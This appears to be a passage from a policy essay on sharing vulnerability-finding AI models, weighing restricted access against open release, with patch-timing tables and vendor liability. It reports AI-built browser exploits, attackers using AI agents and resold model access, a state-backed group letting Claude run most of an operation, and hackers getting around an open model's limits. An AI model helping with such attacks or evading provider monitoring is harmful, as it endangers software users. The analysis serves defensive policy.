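A weak result from one open model can also be falsely reassuring. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% in a British and American study of hacking ability in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, from June, on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.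 AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same since July, when it estimated the gap at four to seven months.

ENISA's July paper reported an expectation that open-weight models would take nine to twelve months to catch up with frontier models. A vendor that planned its repairs around that estimate would have had less time than it expected.

### The head start in days

Suppose a vendor gets access to a model on day *a*. It needs *s* days to search its product and confirm the flaws, *r* days to write, test and release a patch, and customers take *u* days to install it. They are safe on day

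*a* + *s* + *r* + *u*

Let the open-weight model arrive on day 195, the middle of Barry's range. From then on, attackers can find the flaw for themselves.

A patch may help attackers learn about a flaw sooner, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. The model built web pages that could steal a file from anyone who visited them. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. Preparing the experiment cost more than $100,000,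 and similar spending on attacks against Google's Chrome produced nothing.

The table assumes that attackers can use the flaw two days after the patch comes out, or on day 195 if that is earlier. The browser company needs 20 days to search and 10 to release a patch, and its users install it within a week. The storage company needs 30 days and 60 days, and its device then updates itself within two weeks. (Apart from the open-weight gap and the two-day delay, the numbers are invented.)

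| Vendor | Gets a model | Patch released | Customers safe | Days at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser company | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 37 | 5 |
| Storage company | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 104 | 12 |
| Storage company whose customers take six months to install the patch | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 270 | 178 |
| Storage company admitted late | Day 120 | Day 210 | Day 224 | 29 |
| Storage company never admitted, which uses the open-weight model | Day 195 | Day 285 | Day 299 | 104 |

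With early access, the storage company's customers are at risk for 12 days instead of 104. Customers who install the patch slowly benefit much less. Attackers learn of the flaw from the patch more than three months before they could have found it themselves, and those customers are at risk for 178 days. That is still less than the 270 days they would have faced if the vendor had started on day 195.

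The last row weakens the fairness objection. If the developer had published the model for everyone on day 0, attackers and the storage company would have started together, and the company's customers would also have been at risk for 104 days. Restriction therefore puts the excluded vendor's customers at risk for no longer than open release would, although they miss the protection that a competitor's customers get. That is a good reason to admit more vendors, but not to give everybody the model.

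A storage company that needs 104 days to protect its customers has to get the model by day 91 to finish before the open-weight model arrives. If the gap is only four months, or about 120 days, the deadline is day 16. A provider that spends half a year deciding which small vendors to admit effectively excludes them, because they would get the model too late.

The head start from restricting access is useful only if attackers don't obtain the model early, through a stolen password or a dishonest customer, and vendors immediately start repairing the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. Prompt repair is far from certain, since maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by early November. Liability can increase the pressure on vendors to repair flaws, but volunteers owe no compensation, and customers have little legal reason to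 install patches sooner.

The calculation also covers only one model, and it has to be restarted for each stronger one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on 1 December that when two OpenAI models solved AISI's Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. A storage company that had just repaired everything Mythos Preview could find might have to search again.

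### What attackers are using

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combine software that security testers built to run AI agents with cheap open models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The best known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it.

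Keeping the strongest models from the public does little to stop someone who runs an open model on their own computer. Identity checks and account security can hinder resellers, who need accounts to resell access. These measures control who uses a closed model, and a provider can apply them whether it has fifty customers or thousands.

The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An agent might find in minutes a forgotten password that a human attacker would have missed. A head start in finding unknown flaws would not have helped the victims much, though patches for known flaws might have.

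Attackers may have stuck to old weaknesses partly because access to powerful models is restricted, or they may not need such models. The evidence fits either explanation. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. By early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Vendors may have fixed the flaws in time, or attackers may have had easier targets.

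In a reply to Anthropic on 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The model was capable enough to be useful, having built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

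The NCSC's report seven weeks later casts some doubt on Lambert's argument but does not refute it, because the rise it describes involves open models in general and old weaknesses. The lack of a public link to GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence, because no AI provider has a record when an attacker runs a model privately. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* similarly notes that Anthropic's misuse figures cover only its own models and may miss skilled attackers who choose open ones to avoid monitoring.

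Providers can do more about attackers who use their closed models. ISACA's *AI driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* describes a Chinese-backed group that had Claude carry out 80% to 90% of each operation, with people stepping in at four to six points. A provider that notices such a customer can close the account, but the customer can then move to an open model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who by June had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get around the limits on GLM-5.2, an open model.

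Restricting access can therefore delay attacks that need a model better than any open one, but it cannot prevent the attacks that the NCSC reported this autumn. Vendor liability can prevent only those that depend on a flaw in a product. It cannot prevent an attack that uses a password an employee left in a public file, for example, because that is the employer's mistake rather than the vendor's.

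### Five ways to share a model

A developer whose new model finds flaws better than any open model has several choices, and liability affects each differently.

| Arrangement | Who gains | Who is still at risk | What liability adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors first | Admitted vendors and their customers | Customers of excluded vendors | A reason to use the time, but also a bill for vendors that never had it |
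| A limited group until a set date | The same vendors, for a known period | Customers whose vendor cannot finish by that date | A deadline that vendors and courts can both see |
| Verified access for anyone | Small vendors, maintainers and researchers who pass the checks | Targets of criminals who pass them too | Few excuses for a vendor that never searched |
| A public scanning service | Vendors and maintainers without security staff | Customers of vendors that do not use it or ignore the results | A dated record of what the vendor knew |
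| Open release | Anyone with enough computing power, including claimants' experts | Everyone, until patches arrive | Full pressure on vendors, with no time to prepare |

Giving the model to vendors first makes most sense when one flaw could affect many people and a few companies can fix it, as with browsers and operating systems. But thousands of small companies make routers, cameras and storage devices, and a programme with fifty members will leave out almost all of them. Liability makes their exclusion worse, because the Directive puts particular pressure on makers of consumer devices.

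Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the standing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks may be enough to test safeguards, but it is too short for vendors to fix vulnerabilities, since even the browser company in the table needs 37 days and the storage company needs 104.

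A longer period with a published end date would work better with vendor liability than an open-ended restriction. The storage company would know how long it had. After that date, it could not argue in court that the model was unavailable, which would settle part of the dispute over accessible knowledge. The developer would have to choose a date late enough for most vendors to finish but before an open-weight model made the restriction irrelevant. In the example, that date would fall between day 104 and day 195, and this range applies only to vendors admitted near the start.

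Verified access lets in more of the companies that liability affects, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a form of it. Its weakness is that a criminal with a clean record and a registered company may pass the identity check. The provider can still monitor that customer's activity and close the account, which it could not do with a downloaded model. For an ordinary vendor that wants to search its own code, the risk seems low enough that the provider should have to explain a refusal.

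Users of a scanning service submit code and get back a list of flaws, without getting access to the model itself. Z.ai launched one called OpenVuln alongside GLM-5.3 to scan code repositories, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a reprinted Wired article. Such a service would suit a small storage company that has no one to run an AI agent. But if anyone can scan any public repository, attackers can use the service to find flaws in other people's code. The operator could send the results only to the code's maintainers, but this would again shut out independent researchers. The operator could also scan a device's software for a court and send the report to both sides, which would help a family that cannot afford its own expert.

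Each scan would leave a record, which is good evidence of care if the vendor repairs what the service finds. A vendor that expects to repair little may not submit its code, for the same reason it might avoid searching on its own. A regulator could address this by treating regular scans as part of the effective testing the Cyber Resilience Act requires.

Open release of an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities lets small vendors, researchers and claimants' experts use it without anyone's permission and keep sensitive code on their own computers. It also gives attackers the tool on the same day, and the developer cannot take it back. Liability cannot make a patch available that day if the vendor needs 104 days to protect its customers.

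Most of the argument for restricting a model disappears once someone else publishes an equally capable open model. In December 2026 anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so refusing a small vendor access to Mythos 5 no longer keeps that level of ability from attackers. Anthropic has a better case for restricting the newer Mythos 5.2, but only until an open model matches it.
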